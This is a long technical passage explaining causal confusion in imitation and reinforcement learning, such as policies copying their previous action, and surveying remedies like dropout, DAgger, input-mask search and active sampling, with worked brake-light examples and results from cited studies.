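Causal discovery algorithms use additional variables to try to infer the direction of the arrows in a causal graph. The PC algorithm, one of the best known, tests which variables become independent once certain others are known, and keeps the graphs that match the results. It assumes faithfulness, meaning that the data contain no independencies except those the graph implies.

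Deterministic relations break this assumption. Suppose a traffic signal stays red for exactly 60 time steps, and a countdown beside it shows how many remain. The previous image then determines whether the signal is red now. Once the previous image is included, the current colour adds nothing to the prediction of the driver's braking, so the algorithm finds no influence of the signal on the driver. The same happens with anything that stays constant, such as the destination of a journey.

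De Haan and colleagues ran into this problem in MountainCar, where the previous position, speed and action determine the new position and speed. Each input alone was informative about the expert's action. Once they accounted for the previous state and action, the two real causes added only 0.013 and 0.019 bits of information, and the nuisance input, a copy of the previous action, added 0.027. The true value for the copy is zero, so differences this small are probably estimation error. The test would have rejected all three inputs, including the two that the expert used.

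Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) tried a different method in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. It estimates each input's causal contribution from recordings alone. In 27 Atari games with the previous action shown on the screen, the method's average score was worse than random play. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of inferring causes from images.

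### What the engineer can find out

A wiring diagram can show whether the brake light is a cause or an effect of braking when the recordings can't. If the brake pedal closes the switch that powers the light, the light is an effect. Accurate timestamps can also rule out the light as a cause, because a light that came on a millisecond after the driver pressed the brake did not cause the press. Sensor documentation shows whether a reading describes one moment or an average, and how long the sensor takes to produce it.

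With these facts, an engineer can restrict a policy to inputs that were available before the choice. A reading can become available after the moment it describes. If a hazard detector takes 0.3 seconds to process an image, a driver who has to act at 10:00:00.1 cannot use its result for 10:00:00.0.

*BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to robots that choose actions using images of important past events. A separate model needs three to five seconds to recognise an event, so *BPP* withholds every event from the last three seconds during training. Otherwise the policy would learn to rely on images that arrive too late when the robot is running.

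The rule excludes same-step effects but not lagged ones, and it doesn't say whether a policy should use them.

### Auditing the inputs

An audit can start by listing, for each column, the time each value describes and the time it became available. The engineer must remove any value that became available after the action or replace it with the latest earlier reading. Shifting whole windows, as in the hospital data, is a cruder version of this correction. The check works only if the clocks are right, and it does not detect lagged effects.

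Another warning sign is implausibly high accuracy, especially when the expert changes what they are doing. Human reaction times vary, so a model that predicts the exact 50-millisecond row in which a driver starts to brake has probably received information from after the press. However, an expert who follows a strict rule can also be very predictable. A harmful input can also be hard to spot by how informative it is. In MountainCar, the copy of the previous action was more informative than one of the real causes and less informative than the other, so ranking the inputs by information would not have singled it out.

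If an input is suspect, the engineer can train a new policy without it, which shows how much the task requires that input. Hiding the input from a policy that has already learned to use it shows instead how much that policy relies on it. In an experiment in *WorldToken* (2026), robot policies trained with ten time steps of history succeeded in only 28 per cent of attempts when they received a single step, while policies trained with a single step succeeded in 47 per cent.

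Park and colleagues retrained a clone for ordinary Pong with the score display covered. It played well whether or not the score was visible, while the clone trained with the score visible played badly in both cases. Retraining without an input can fail to fix the problem when another input carries the same information. The drone, for example, copied its measured velocity once its last command was no longer an input.

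The last check compares the policy's errors on recorded data with its results when it acts, so it needs a simulator or a safe place to test. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) trained driving networks on about 60 days of human driving. The basic clone predicted held-out driving more accurately than the final network, but in simulation it hit a parked car in about half of the trials, compared with 10 per cent for the final network.

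That gap does not show that the basic clone was copying its own past. Bansal and colleagues took a precaution against copying in both networks, but only the final network also trained on artificial swerves and received penalties for collisions. A difference between recorded and actual performance is therefore evidence of a problem, but not of its cause.

Wen and colleagues used a more specific test for copying. They trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it, first on the expert's runs and then on the clone's. If the clone's actions are easier to predict than the expert's, the clone is probably repeating itself. In six simulated robot tasks, the prediction error was 3 to nearly 40 times larger for the expert than for the clone.

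### Hiding the past at random

As a precaution, Bansal and colleagues used a form of dropout, which hides part of a network's input or internal activity at random during training. Their network received an overhead image that included a trail of the car's positions over the last eight seconds. They worried that the network would learn to stop at a stop sign only if the trail showed the car already slowing down, so in half of the training examples they removed the trail and left only the current position.

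All of their networks handled simple tests with stop signs and red lights, but all were trained with the dropout, so the tests don't show how much it contributed. De Haan and colleagues found that randomly hiding inputs helped in MountainCar, Hopper and UpNDown, but not in Pong or Enduro. When Wen and colleagues applied dropout to the older observation in six robot tasks, the resulting policy did worse than ordinary behavioral cloning in five of them.

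In the earlier driving example, with a lagged light and a noisy hazard detector, suppose the engineers hide the light in half of the recorded steps and mark it as "missing". The network can then learn one rule for when the light is missing and another for when it is visible. The light is always visible on the road, so the policy uses the second rule. This is the same rule it learned when the light was never hidden, so the policy still never starts braking.

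Now suppose that a hidden light looks exactly like a light that is off. The network can't tell the two apart, so it has to use one rule for both:

P(hazard | light looks off, detector fires) = (0.5 × 0.0152 + 0.5 × 0.19) / (0.5 × 0.0544 + 0.5 × 0.23) = 0.72

The first number in each bracket comes from steps where the light really was off, and the second from steps where the engineers hid it. Without dropout, the probability was 0.28. With dropout, the policy brakes whenever the detector fires and does as well as a policy that never had the light as an input. Hiding the light in only 14 per cent of the steps would be enough.

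The same trick fails when the light is recorded in the same step as the braking it reflects. If the engineers give the policy the latest available reading on the road, it brakes at the first alarm and never releases the brake, because the light in the recorded data was on only when the driver was braking. Deleting the light's column from the data is simpler and works better.

### Removing only the surplus information

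Dropout hides useful and harmful information together. Wen and colleagues designed a method that tries to separate them, using three networks:

1. An encoder turns the last two observations into a summary.
2. A decoder predicts the expert's present action from the summary.
3. An adversary learns to predict the previous action from the summary and the present action.

Training rewards the encoder for helping the decoder and penalises it for helping the adversary. The adversary also receives the present action as an input, so the encoder has to remove from its summary only the information about the previous action that the present action doesn't already provide. Without that input, the encoder would have to remove everything related to the previous action, including much of what the decoder needs, because an expert's consecutive actions are usually similar.

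The full method also penalises the encoder for every extra bit of information in the summary. Wen and colleagues tested it on simulated robots whose observations left out their speed. The average rewards were:

| Task | One observation | Two observations | Two, adversary without present action | Two, full method | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 1,629 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 322 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
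| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 607 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −55 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,310 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 795 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

The full method beat the ordinary two-observation clone in every task, although it scored far below the expert in Humanoid. In Hopper, a version without the extra penalty earned more than twice the ordinary clone's reward, even though its errors on held-out recordings were more than ten times as large. Wen and colleagues say that the method did not yet improve results significantly when the inputs were images.

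In the driving example, the method would select the right input, the detector's reading. Once we know whether there is a hazard now, that reading gives no further information about whether there was one a moment ago, so it doesn't help the adversary. The lagged light reveals the previous action directly, so the encoder has to remove it.

This works because the useful input contains no surplus information about the past, but that is not always the case. Suppose the detector also measured how far a pedestrian had walked into the road. A pedestrian in the middle of the road has been there for a while, so the driver was probably already braking. The adversary could infer the earlier braking from the pedestrian's position, so the encoder would have to blur a measurement that the policy needs.

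The method gives no protection against a light that shows the action taken in the same step. The adversary already has that action, so the light adds no information for the method to remove.

### Dropping objects and following the expert's gaze

Ordinary dropout is not well suited to images, because the network can still recognize a symbol that shows the previous action when a few random pixels of it are hidden. Park and colleagues therefore hid whole objects. They first trained a network to represent each image as a grid of codes from a dictionary of 512. Patches that showed similar things, such as the paddles in Pong, tended to get the same or similar codes. When they trained the clone, they tossed a coin for each code to decide whether to blank every part of the grid that had it.

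The clones' scores are scaled so that random play is 0 and human play is 100. In the 27 Atari games with the previous action shown on the screen, dropping objects raised the average score from 73 to 106, while ordinary dropout raised it to 79. Dropping objects raised the median only from 44 to 51, so large gains in a few games account for much of the improvement in the average. In the CARLA driving simulator, the same method raised success on routes with one turn from 43 to 70 per cent.

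Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't identify which objects are causes. It makes the clone rely less on any single object, whether that object is a nuisance or the ball. In later tests on recordings of human players, Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that dropping objects improved the clones' scores by an average of 11 per cent when the previous action was shown on the screen and 13 per cent when it wasn't. This suggests that much of the benefit has little to do with the previous action.

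In their own method, GABRIL, the researchers record the expert's gaze with an eye tracker during the demonstrations and turn it into a map of the important parts of each image. They then train the clone to choose the expert's action while making its internal activity match this map. The clone does not need the eye tracker when it plays.

GABRIL raised scores by an average of 27 per cent with the previous action on the screen and 13 per cent without it, so it does seem to reduce reliance on the symbol. It did not repair all the damage:

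| Game | Ordinary clone, ordinary screen | Ordinary clone, previous action shown | GABRIL, previous action shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| DemonAttack | 733.9 | 263.2 | 436.7 |
| Qbert | 8,645.8 | 3,597.1 | 5,839.8 |

On Atari, GABRIL combined with an older method that uses gaze to decide where to apply dropout had the best average of the methods tested. In CARLA, GABRIL improved the driving score by about 8 per cent, based on a single trained model for each method.

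GABRIL assumes that the expert's gaze does not depend on the nuisance variables. This is reasonable for a symbol in the corner of a game or a light on the dashboard, because players and drivers have little reason to look at them. It is less reasonable for a speedometer, which drivers do look at and which also reveals their recent actions. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say their method is not designed to stop a policy from copying past actions that it can infer from a sequence of images. A driver has to watch the road, for example, and successive views of it show how the car has been moving.

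### Robots that need a long memory

The methods described so far are designed to keep information about the past out of the policy. Much recent robot research aims to include it, because many tasks are impossible without memory. For example, a robot looking for a key has to know which drawers it has already opened. Many of these robots use diffusion policies, which start with random numbers and remove the noise in stages to produce a block of actions.

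Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) used a version of Wen and colleagues' test for copying in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*. An older type of policy, which directly predicts an average action, repeated itself more than the expert did. Diffusion policies had the opposite fault, with actions that depended on the previous action much less than the expert's did.

Torne and colleagues therefore trained the policy to predict its past actions as well as future ones, so it had to retain the kind of information that an adversary would remove. When the robot acts, it can generate several candidate action sequences and choose the one whose reconstructed past best matches what it did. In four real tasks that required memory, policies trained this way succeeded 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 15 per cent for policies without history. Policies that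 had history but were not trained to predict past actions almost always failed in three of the four tasks.

Mark and colleagues then compared past-action prediction with their own method, BPP, which gives the policy the current image and a few images of key events instead of the whole history. Someone first describes the events that matter, such as "a drawer is open and its inside is visible". A model that understands images and text checks for them once a second. The success rates on real robots were:

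| Task | Current image only | Whole history | Whole history, predicting past actions | Key events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search drawers for a key | 11% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Scoop marshmallows twice | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
| Replace a mug | 0% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Sort and restack a puzzle | 7% | 21% | 52% | 56% |
| Average of the four tasks | 14% | 13% | 32% | 54% |

Past-action prediction helped most where the past actions showed how far the robot had got. It did little for the drawer search and marshmallow tasks. In those, the arm pulls away in the same way whether or not it has grasped anything, so a policy can reconstruct the movement perfectly without any information about whether the grasp worked.

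Mark and colleagues argue that the main problem is a lack of variety in the recorded histories. They tested this on a simulated robot that had to enter a seven-digit password. They trained the network to report how many buttons it had pressed, which is exactly what the policy needs to know. The training made the reports more accurate on new expert recordings, but when the policy was acting, their accuracy fell from 86 to 18 per cent. The share of passwords it entered correctly fell from 56 to 19 per cent. The network had apparently learned to count from features of the expert's runs that were missing from its own.

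Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) view whole histories more favourably in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*. They trained nearly 200 policies and found that long histories often worked without special treatment, given a suitable network and enough demonstrations. On a version of the marshmallow task, they achieved a high success rate with 100 demonstrations and a history of 92 steps. Mark and colleagues did not, which may have been because their robot and its surroundings were different.

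Long histories still reduced performance when there were few demonstrations. Agarwal and colleagues lessened this effect by varying the length of the history during training. In one version, the policy receives the full history in 80 per cent of the training examples and a random shorter one in the rest. In another, training starts with short histories and gradually adds longer ones. With limited data, varying the length improved success by a factor of 1.25 to 2, depending on the task, compared with the best policy trained on a fixed long history. It also matched the best policies with short histories.

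They also question how much past-action prediction contributes by itself, because all of their fixed-length policies predicted past actions and some still failed. Torne and colleagues had also trained the network's image-processing part on short histories and then frozen it. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, this freezing accounted for some of the success, except on one task. Mark and colleagues found that freezing made their policies substantially worse, so its effect seems to depend on the task or the rest of the design.

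It is also unclear how many of these failures are causal confusion. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' tasks, a robot had to push a block to the centre of a table and later return it to its starting side. Policies with long histories mostly failed at the pushing itself, and those that managed it usually remembered the correct side. This looks more like ordinary overfitting than a policy copying its last action.

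Giving the policy key events has produced the best results so far in a direct comparison on real robots. Nobody has compared it with varying the length of the history, which is easier to apply because it doesn't require listing the events. With enough demonstrations of the mug task, a policy given the whole history matched the one given key events.

### When the past action is needed

Discarding history makes policies worse at some tasks. Mark and colleagues' memoryless policies repeatedly opened and closed the same drawer, and pressed the button to finish after one handful of marshmallows instead of two. In Wen and colleagues' tests, a clone with one observation did worse than an ordinary clone with two in five of the six tasks, even though the second observation made copying possible.

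A past action can be useful in two ways that look identical in a recording. Suppose there is an obstacle in the middle of a wide track. In half of the recorded drives the driver steers left of it at every step, and in the other half the driver steers right at every step. There are two possible explanations:

- **The driver is keeping to a choice.** Both sides are safe, but changing sides halfway would mean hitting the obstacle. The past action is a real cause of the next one, and a policy that repeats its own first choice will always get past.
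- **The driver has read a sign.** Only one side is open, and the sign that shows which is outside the camera's view. The past action is the learner's only clue to the sign, and a policy that repeats its own first choice will take the closed side half the time.

Deleting the past action is a mistake in both cases. Without it, the policy would choose a side again at every step and probably hit the obstacle.

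Dropout, the adversary, dropping objects, past-action prediction and varying the history use only the recorded inputs and actions. These are the same under both explanations, so each method produces the same policy whichever is true. The adversary separates surplus information from useful information, but here the previous action always equals the present one, so no information about the previous action is surplus and the policy can still copy it.

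Methods that use additional information can do better if their assumptions hold. Gaze recordings might show the driver glancing towards the sign, from which the engineers could infer that the images were missing something, but not what was written on the sign. A list of key events would help if it included signs and the sign had been in view earlier in the drive.

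## What do interventions and online learning add?

Recorded drives around the obstacle could not show whether the driver was sticking to an earlier choice or had read a sign. Letting the learned policy drive would show which was true, because it would always get past the obstacle only if the driver had been sticking to a choice. Several methods use experiments like this to choose or correct a policy.

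### One network for every set of inputs

De Haan and colleagues train a policy for each set of inputs that could have caused the expert's actions, then test the policies. They do not try to work out the causes from the recordings.

With n inputs, each of which may or may not be a cause, there are 2ⁿ candidate graphs. A mask G represents each graph as a list of ones and zeros, with a one for every input the policy may use. Training a separate network for each mask would take too long, so a single network learns them all. For each training example, the program draws a mask at random, sets the hidden inputs to zero, and gives the network both the masked inputs and the mask:

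action = f(X ⊙ G, G)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. Because the network also receives the mask, it learns separate rules for when the light is hidden and when it is visible. This was a drawback in the earlier dropout example, but it helps here because the engineers can keep the light hidden on the road too.

The second stage chooses a mask by trial:

1. Give every input a weight of zero.
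2. Draw a mask, including input i with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−wᵢ/τ)), where wᵢ is its weight and τ is a constant that controls how quickly the search settles.
3. Let the policy with that mask complete one episode, and record the total reward.
4. Fit new weights by linear regression, so that the sum of the included inputs' weights predicts the reward as well as possible.
5. Repeat from step 2, and finally keep the inputs with positive weights.

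The linear score keeps the search manageable. Thirty inputs have over a billion masks, but the regression needs only 30 weights and a constant.

If the expert is available but rewards are not, the expert's labels can replace the trial rewards. The program runs the policies, finds the states where different masks disagree most about what to do, and asks the expert which action to take in those states. It then scores each mask by how well its policy matches the expert's answers.

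### A case with three inputs

Suppose the driving policy can use the noisy hazard detector, the lagged light and a same-step light. As before, the car starts with the brake off, and the engineers supply the latest reading for the same-step light. A trial lasts 1,000 steps. The policy gains one point for each hazard step on which it brakes and loses one for each step on which it brakes needlessly.

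The policy that uses only the detector scores 190 − 40 = 150. The other seven never brake and score zero. On the recordings, the detector-only policy is less accurate than every other policy except the one with no inputs.

If the search tries each mask once, the regression gives:

score ≈ 37.5 + 37.5 × detector − 37.5 × lagged light − 37.5 × same-step light

It therefore keeps the detector and drops both lights, and nobody needs to know when either light came on. The formula predicts only 75 points for the best mask, but it ranks the masks correctly.

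This example is also hard for the method because every score is zero, and the search learns nothing, until a trial uses the detector alone. That takes eight trials on average with three inputs, but would take about a billion with 30 inputs and only one working mask. The method depends on partly correct masks scoring somewhat better than bad ones.

Using a linear score to select inputs can also lead to a bad choice when the inputs interfere with each other. Suppose a policy earns 100 using only a detector, 80 using only a light, 50 using both, and 0 using neither. If the search tries all four combinations equally often, the fitted weights are 35 for the detector and 15 for the light. Because both weights are positive, the search keeps both inputs and the policy earns 50, half of what it would earn with the detector alone.

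### How well the search worked

De Haan and colleagues tested the search on the five tasks in which their clones had done worse when given the previous action as an input. After tens of episodes in MountainCar and Hopper, the search had found the correct inputs and earned nearly as much reward as a clone that was not given the previous action.

They compared it with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a policy practises in the environment until its behaviour is hard to distinguish from the expert's. GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. However, its training curves were much the same with and without the previous action, so it did not seem to suffer from causal confusion. This is probably because GAIL compares the expert's runs with the policy's own, and a policy that keeps repeating its previous action produces runs unlike the expert's.

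Because a single pixel is not a meaningful input, a separate network first compressed each Atari image into 30 or 50 numbers, which lowered the scores somewhat. In Pong and UpNDown, the search matched a clone that never saw the previous action, and in Enduro it improved on the confused clone. GAIL did no better than chance in any of the three games.

Expert labels worked less well than rewards. They closed only part of the gap in MountainCar and Hopper, and they did not help on Atari. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward. For example, a policy can agree with an expert on nearly every frame of Pong and still miss the ball.

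The method also needs inputs that each describe one thing. To test this, they mixed MountainCar's three inputs by a fixed rotation, so that each new input contained some of the position, the speed and the previous action. Scores in this task are negative, and closer to zero is better:

| Source of information | Separate inputs | Mixed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trial episodes | −137 | −145 |
| 20 expert labels | −140 | −165 |

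After mixing, no mask can remove the previous action without also removing part of a real cause.

Trials are dangerous on a real road, where seven of the eight policies in the driving example would hit the first pedestrian. The search is practical only with a simulator or a task where failure does little harm.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, uses expert labels to train the policy itself instead of to choose among masks. Ross and colleagues describe it as a loop:

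1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action is right in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, and train a new policy.
5. Repeat from step 2, and keep whichever policy does best in validation.

In early rounds, the expert can control some of the steps so that a poor policy does not spend all its time in irrelevant situations.

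The combined driving policy, with the detector and the lagged light, shows how this breaks latching. It never brakes, so the light stays off during its first 1,000 steps. The driver, watching the road, labels the 200 hazard steps "brake". Adding these steps to 1,000 recorded ones gives:

P(hazard | light off, detector fires) = (0.0152 + 0.19) / (0.0544 + 0.23) = 0.72

The recording alone gave 0.28. The new policy follows the detector, and about 160 steps of the learner's own driving would have been enough to change the rule.

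Later rounds can undo the repair. Once the policy follows the detector, an unlit light means that the detector was silent a step ago, which is evidence against a hazard. In these new runs, a hazard is present in only 38 per cent of the cases where the light is off and the detector fires. After nine more rounds of 1,000 steps, the pooled figure falls just below one half and the policy stops braking again. The next run contains many missed hazards, which raises the figure again. It is therefore better to keep the best policy than the last one. Ross and colleagues' guarantee is likewise only that some policy in the sequence is good.

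DAgger lets the learner combine several of the detector's readings without mistaking its own actions for the expert's. It doesn't supply information that the learner lacks. The detector is still wrong in 5 per cent of steps, and labelling can't correct a false reading. Ortega and colleagues recommend similar teaching for causal reasons, with an expert labelling the learner's run with what the expert would have done.

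Swamy and colleagues prove that a learner trained on its own runs can match the expert's average reward over a long enough run if the history eventually reveals the hidden fact, early mistakes are recoverable, and the learner can represent a suitable policy. Their bound for behaviour cloning adds up the errors from every step, and in some problems early mistakes do reduce the reward by that much. In their tests, simulated robots had to run at a target speed that the learner couldn't see. Adding five steps of history made behaviour clones worse, while DAgger showed no sharp drop and eventually predicted the expert's actions better with the history than without it.

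DAgger's drawback is that it needs many expert labels. In de Haan and colleagues' tests with the previous action visible, it needed hundreds in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to reach rewards that their search reached with far fewer. The search needed fewer labels because it used them only to choose among policies it had already trained.

### When the labels switch on the light

DAgger can fail completely if the logger stores each label together with that label's effect. Suppose the driver labels the learner's run by pressing the real brake pedal, while software controls the brakes. The pedal switches on the dashboard light, and the logger reads the light after the press. The light then matches the label in every new row, as it did in the original recording. After any number of rounds, a policy that copies the light still matches every recorded label, but it never brakes if the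 light is off at the start.

The result is different if the driver uses a separate labelling pedal and the light responds only to the learner's braking. A hazard that the learner ignores now produces a row with the light off and the label "brake". After one round, the policy brakes at the first alarm but never releases the brake, because in the original recording the driver was always braking when the light was on. The policy's next run contains many steps with the light on, no hazard and the label "don't brake". After the second round, the policy follows the detector.

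If the original recording includes a light that shows the expert's action at the same time step, DAgger can correct the resulting error in the learner's policy, provided that the light readings in the new data reflect the learner's actions and not the expert's labels.

### Changing only the starting state

Many experimenters can't question the expert during a run or measure rewards, but they can decide how each run begins. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses that choice to find nuisance inputs.

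Late in a run, nearly all variables are correlated because the same earlier states and actions have influenced them. The first step has less shared history, and choosing the starting state at random removes more of it. Pfrommer and colleagues record many expert runs from random starting states and check each observed feature at the first step. They mask a feature unless at least one variable of the underlying state is statistically related both to that feature and to one of the expert's first few actions.

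For the driver, the underlying state might include a pedestrian's position. Randomizing that position changes both the view through the windscreen and the braking, so the method keeps the view. The lagged brake light at the first step can't depend on where the experimenters have just put the pedestrian, so the method masks it.

The guarantees rest on four assumptions:

- The causal relations are the same at every time step.
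- The expert responds only to observations that derive from the underlying state.
- The expert responds to a change within a known number of steps.
- The probabilities vary smoothly, a technical condition that makes the statistical test reliable.

Under these assumptions, and with unlimited runs, the method almost surely never masks a real cause. It may keep some nuisance features. Randomising the starting state never makes it keep more of them, and in some systems helps it remove features that it would keep with ordinary starts.

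Pfrommer and colleagues tested their method on two simulated tasks, with the previous action drawn in a corner of the image. In CartPole, where a policy balances a pole on a cart, the colour of a square showed the last push. In Reacher, where it controls a two-jointed arm, the position of a red dot showed the last two motor commands. The masked policies did much better than ordinary clones on both tasks. They nearly matched clones trained with the corner covered by hand in CartPole, but a gap remained in Reacher, probably because the compressed image did not separate the dot cleanly from the arm. Like de Haan and colleagues' search, the method needs inputs that each describe one thing.

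The method would not remove a brake light recorded in the same step as the braking decision. If the logger reads the light after the first braking decision, a pedestrian's starting position affects the light through the braking, so the light passes both tests. The method would also keep a speedometer, because speed is part of the underlying state and drivers respond to it. A clone could therefore still learn from the speedometer to stay stopped.

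### Does learning by acting remove the problem?

In online reinforcement learning, the agent collects its own data by acting, and there is a strong argument that this avoids hidden common causes. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) gives the example of a hockey player deciding whether to shoot. An injury affects both the decision and the chance of scoring. A coach who doesn't know about the injury may misjudge how well shooting works, but the player knows about it and can take it into account.

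In general, if X includes everything that influenced the choice of action, then:

P(outcome | X, do(action)) = P(outcome | X, action)

An agent that chooses actions from its own inputs meets this condition, because only those inputs and chance influence its choice. In *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?*, Schulte and Poupart (2025) express the condition as whether the learner could carry out the policy that produced the data, which it could not do if it were copying an expert with better information.

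The argument also relies on the order of events. Bareinboim and colleagues say that an online learner needs no assumptions about the environment's causal structure beyond the order of the state and action variables. That assumption fails when a state variable is an effect of the action taken in the same step.

The equation can hold even then, as it does in the invented hospital, where a coin toss determined the treatment. But it no longer helps the doctor choose a treatment, because the doctor doesn't yet know the patient's later pressure.

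Learning by acting solves most of the problem when the live inputs contain only what is available before each choice. The policy can't use the same-step light because it doesn't exist yet. It can still use a lagged light, but an agent that ignores an alarm while that light is off will hit pedestrians and lose reward. As long as it sometimes tries braking, it can learn that braking is better. This may partly explain why Canevaro and colleagues' planner, which practised in a simulator, benefited from knowing the car's own speed and steering while their clones did not.

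Acting does not help if the software stores the wrong inputs. Many agents keep their past steps in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. If the hospital's agent sees the pressure before each decision but its buffer stores the pressure measured afterwards, it learns the same misleading values as an agent trained on the late readings. If its table of values starts at zero, it again treats nobody.

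More experience doesn't correct this error. Whenever the agent tries treating a patient with low pressure, the pressure returns to normal and the buffer records the result under "normal". The agent's predictions for untreated patients are also exactly right, so nothing in its results looks wrong. Engineers can prevent the error by saving the exact input the policy received when it chose the action.

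A simulator can cause a similar error while the policy is acting. Suppose it replays recorded camera images while the policy controls a simulated car, and each image includes a dashboard light that shows what the human driver did at that moment. The policy can earn a high reward throughout training by copying the light, then fail on the road, where no human is operating the light.

### Correlations that exploration never breaks

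Even with correctly timed inputs, an agent learns only about situations it has encountered. *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration* (Lyle, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows that online agents can suffer from causal confusion when they explore too little, even if they use algorithms proven to act almost optimally after a limited amount of experience.

Such proofs concern the environment in which the agent learned, so they do not rule out confusion. If two features always agree there, a policy that relies on the wrong one can be optimal. *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration* reports that even a mild change in the environment can then cause catastrophic failure. Lyle and colleagues propose an exploration strategy that tests causal hypotheses by acting, and found that it avoided confusion better than existing methods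 on a range of tasks.

Exploration can break only correlations that the agent's actions affect. For example, a driving agent can brake on an empty road to see what happens, but it can't make the car in front run a red light. *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Gupta, Rudner and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent learned in mazes where the goal was always at the top right. When the experimenters moved the goal, the agent still went to the top right. It could not have learned the difference between the goal and the top right by exploring the original mazes, so the designers had to vary the goal's position.

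### Choosing rare examples from a fixed record

If a record already contains examples that break the correlation, a learner may be able to use them without collecting more. Gupta and colleagues tested this with active sampling, which trains more often on the most informative rows. In one version, they trained several value networks and favoured rows where the networks' estimates of how good an action was compared with the alternatives differed. Another version favoured rows with large prediction errors.

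The first test was a small traffic game in which a yellow tile flashed whenever the vehicle in front was stopped. Stopping only when the tile flashed was right in 98 per cent of the data, but wrong when the agent was first in line at a red light. Conservative Q-learning, an offline method, took four times as many training steps to learn the task with the tile as without it. Favouring rows where the networks disagreed removed most of this delay.

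In a maze test, the goal was at the top right in 6,000 recorded episodes and in a random place in 200. Active sampling matched ordinary sampling's best score in half as many steps, although the final scores were similar. In the racing game Enduro, with the previous action shown on the screen, active sampling raised the final reward by about 40 per cent. It also did better with 70 per cent of the data than ordinary sampling did with all of it.

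Gupta and colleagues trained conservative Q-learning on 20 Atari games with and without the previous action on the screen, and only a few games, including Enduro, showed this kind of confusion. The behaviour clones in *GABRIL* did worse in all 15 games tested when the previous action was on the screen. Rewards may have protected the Q-learning agents, but the two experiments used different recordings and training methods, so the comparison is only suggestive.

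Active sampling cannot help if the correlation is perfect, because when a same-step light matches the brake in every row, there are no informative rows to sample more often. The method can also waste samples on rows that are hard to predict only because they are noisy, a problem Gupta and colleagues say they have not yet tested for.

### Changing a trained policy's inputs

Engineers can also look for confusion after training by setting one input to an unusual value and watching what the policy does. *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) does this systematically for agents trained by reinforcement learning. The method first finds critical states, where the agent's expected reward is higher than in any state it could move to next. In each critical state, the method changes a single feature to create a situation the agent has rarely met, then runs the policy for a few steps.

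An agent's failure after the change does not prove confusion, because the change may have made the task impossible. Gajcin and Dusparic therefore also train a masked network, as de Haan and colleagues did, and run its policies in the same situation. If a policy that ignores some feature does much better than the original, the procedure flags the state.

In one test, researchers used a taxi game in which a description of the passenger usually matched the destination, and deliberately trained a policy to rely on the description. The procedure flagged four of the 16 critical states it examined. All four were drop-offs; it did not flag the pick-ups, where the destination doesn't matter yet. In a traffic game, it flagged the one critical state in which the agent was at a red light and the car in front drove on. After the researchers retrained both policies to use the suggested features, the procedure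 flagged no states.

De Haan and colleagues' search uses a single mask for the whole task, so it has to keep or drop each input everywhere. This can be too crude. In the traffic game, the agent should ignore the movement of the car in front when deciding whether to obey a red light, but needs that input to avoid a collision when the light is green.

The test was small, and Gajcin and Dusparic call it exploratory. They built the confusion into the policies, considered only four of the 32 possible sets of inputs in the taxi game, and identified the problem areas by hand.

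The basic check would work for either kind of brake light. In a simulator, an engineer can put a pedestrian in the road, hold the light input at "off", and see whether the car brakes.
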